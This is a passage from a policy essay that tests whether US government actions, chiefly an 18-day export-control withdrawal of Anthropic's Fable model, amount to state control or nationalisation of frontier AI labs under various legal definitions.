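The second half holds less well. The separate-rate test covers decisions as well as shares, yet Anthropic currently passes it because the government has not taken over its decisions about prices, contracts, managers or profits. The important difference between the tests seems to be whether they can count powers that come from law. Only the CFIUS and EU definitions clearly can, and the EU definition does so only by exception.

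Each test's purpose explains its result. Delaware's rule protects small shareholders from a large one who could profit at their expense through deals with the company. A government that orders a recall hurts all shareholders alike and isn't making a deal with the company, so the harm the rule is meant to prevent doesn't arise. CFIUS tries to prevent harm before it happens, which justifies a very broad definition of control, and that breadth does little harm because the definition applies only to foreign investors.

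EU merger law exempts the exercise of public powers because a new safety law could otherwise count as a merger. Statisticians want to know whose debts belong in the public accounts, and a government veto over a lab's model releases doesn't make taxpayers responsible for the lab's borrowing.

The public-body test is for tracing subsidies to a government, so it depends on whether a company exercises governmental authority, and obeying a regulator doesn't count. Anthropic may come closest to a governmental task in its work for the National Security Agency. The Cairo Review says the company has placed engineers inside the agency to help with cyber operations against China. But Anthropic only helps with those operations, and the agency holds the authority for them.

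The State Influence Index deliberately excludes regulation, so it is a poor guide to how much control a government has when it exerts most of that control by sending letters.

### Can 18 days amount to control?

Some tests require only that the state could influence a company's decisions, while others require that it has done so. The government has publicly used export controls to take a frontier lab's models off the market once, when one company had to withdraw two models for 18 days. Suppose a lab releases ten models in a year, shows officials all ten in advance and has to withdraw one for 18 days. Under a test that requires actual influence, the state decided one release, and only temporarily, but it could have decided all ten, which is enough for a test that requires only the possibility.

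The CFIUS and EU merger tests both depend on whether control could be exercised, and the government has deliberately kept that possibility open. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the "right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. A directive of this kind, he said, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, so the government can act quickly and against any lab.

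However, EU merger law requires a party to be actually able to use its power, and the legal basis for this power is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, but it covered foreign nationals from any country.

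A deeper problem is that the rules count giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the company "releases" it to that person. A Fable user sends questions and gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with enough effort.

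A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. If the lawsuit succeeded, the government could lose much of its veto. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in Lawfare that the weights are the clearest fit for export controls, but that a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users. Under such a control, the government would have more power over who works on a model than over who may use it.

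For now, the legal doubt has not much weakened the government's control. Politico reported, according to Bove, that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. When the order came, the company complied the same day, although it thought the order was wrong. This is good evidence that the company complied because of the government's formal power, and cases with both a refused request and an obeyed order about the same product are rare.

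Tests that require the state to have actually exercised control give a narrower answer. Under *Stardust Marine*, the European case on state aid, or the effective control test in international law, the shutdown would count as the government's act, with the written order as direct evidence. But each later decision would need its own evidence. Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 in November would count as the company's own decision unless someone could show that officials had shaped it.

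The European statistical rules fall in between, because they count a golden share's reserve powers only if those powers influence current policy. By that standard, the June directive is still some evidence of control. Anthropic has promised the government early access to important new models, and Bove suggests that the risk of another shutdown could complicate the company's plan to list its shares.

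Uncertainty about when the government will act may increase that influence. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether other models with similar abilities had faced the same standard. A lab that can't answer such questions has good reason to consult officials before every launch.

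The 18 days are therefore strong evidence that the government has a standing power over the release of the most capable closed models, unless a court takes that power away. They are weak evidence that it controls the company, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale and the government did not take over its research budget or board.

### Is it nationalisation?

Nationalisation ordinarily means that the state takes ownership of a company. No leading American lab is close to being nationalised in that sense, and most writers who use the word about AI mean something looser. They disagree partly because they use different tests without naming them.

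Triolo, writing in the Cairo Review, thinks that "soft nationalization is already underway", although formal nationalisation is not near. He asks whether the lab, the government or the cloud company hosting a model decides when it is safe enough for general release. He includes the cloud company because Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm about Fable 5. His approach is close to the EU's test of decisive influence, applied to the one decision where the government has gained most, but "nationalization" is too strong a word for a veto over releases. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, similarly sees the Pentagon dispute, the Fable shutdown and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as pointing the same way.

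Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, says that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes as signs of it. His list resembles the statisticians' eight indicators but has no thresholds, so any amount of state involvement can qualify. For example, India's reported interest in a small stake in the AI company Sarvam counts because public money and computing power helped to build the company.

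Kalash then recommends that governments hold their stakes through a separate fund, with votes capped or suspended and no power over what models produce. That design makes sense if the aim is to share profits without gaining control. But it means a state could nationalise part of a lab, in his sense, without making any of the lab's decisions.

The 2025 paper *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* uses the word "nationalise" more carefully. It argues that the US government could increase its control over frontier labs without literally nationalising them and still produce a similar result in practice. This is a test of effects, and showing that the result was similar would require evidence on more than releases.

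Others see regulation, or the start of it. The White House denies that it oversees all new models, and Kessler described the June directive as the outcome of a risk assessment, as a drug regulator might. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the June order rejects mandatory licensing but builds a benchmark that a workable mandatory system would need. This view in effect relies on the EU's exemption for public powers, or on the statisticians' presumption that regulating an industry is not controlling its firms.

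That presumption is strongest for rules that apply to everyone, and so far the government has mostly not acted through such rules. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy". The critics who speak of de facto licensing, such as Conner and the Foundation for American Innovation, accept that a state may regulate but object that nobody knows the requirements. They implicitly judge control by how freely officials can refuse approval.

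The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the broadest test. It calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "partnerships" the "soft" kind, and argues that all of them lead to government control of the technology. Its objection therefore covers both Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in large AI companies and a small stake negotiated by the Trump administration. It also covers pressure from officials, because the institute fears that politicians will use any hold over a lab to influence its models' answers.

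A low threshold makes some sense as a response to that fear, just as the American law on TikTok did not require proof that China had manipulated anything. But it is too blunt as a measure of control. R Street cites the U.S. Steel plant in Illinois as a warning about government stakes, but the government's power there came from a special veto. A 5% stake without votes would carry no such veto and would not change Anthropic's position under the seven tests. The James Madison Institute, another critic of government control, makes a stronger argument when it warns that an administration able to block releases could extract concessions from labs. Anthropic's promises in June show that this can happen, whatever their merits.

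*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that no one controls frontier AI as a whole. It describes a chain from the model through computing power and applications to deployment, in which no organisation controls every link but several can act alone. CFIUS likewise allows more than one party to control a business at once. The description also fits DeepSeek. Liang has voting control and tells investors that research and open models come before short-term profit, but he still needs official registration to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

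None of these writers works through a formal legal test, and the best-known legal disputes about the labs concern questions other than state control. The Harvard Law Review essay is about whether access to Fable is an export. The appeals court in the Pentagon case was concerned with Anthropic's influence over its own models, and the British merger inquiry into OpenAI was about Microsoft. Officials could plausibly have to rule on DeepSeek before any American lab. If DeepSeek tried to buy an American company, CFIUS would have to decide whether the Chinese government controlled it, because deals by state-controlled buyers get closer scrutiny.
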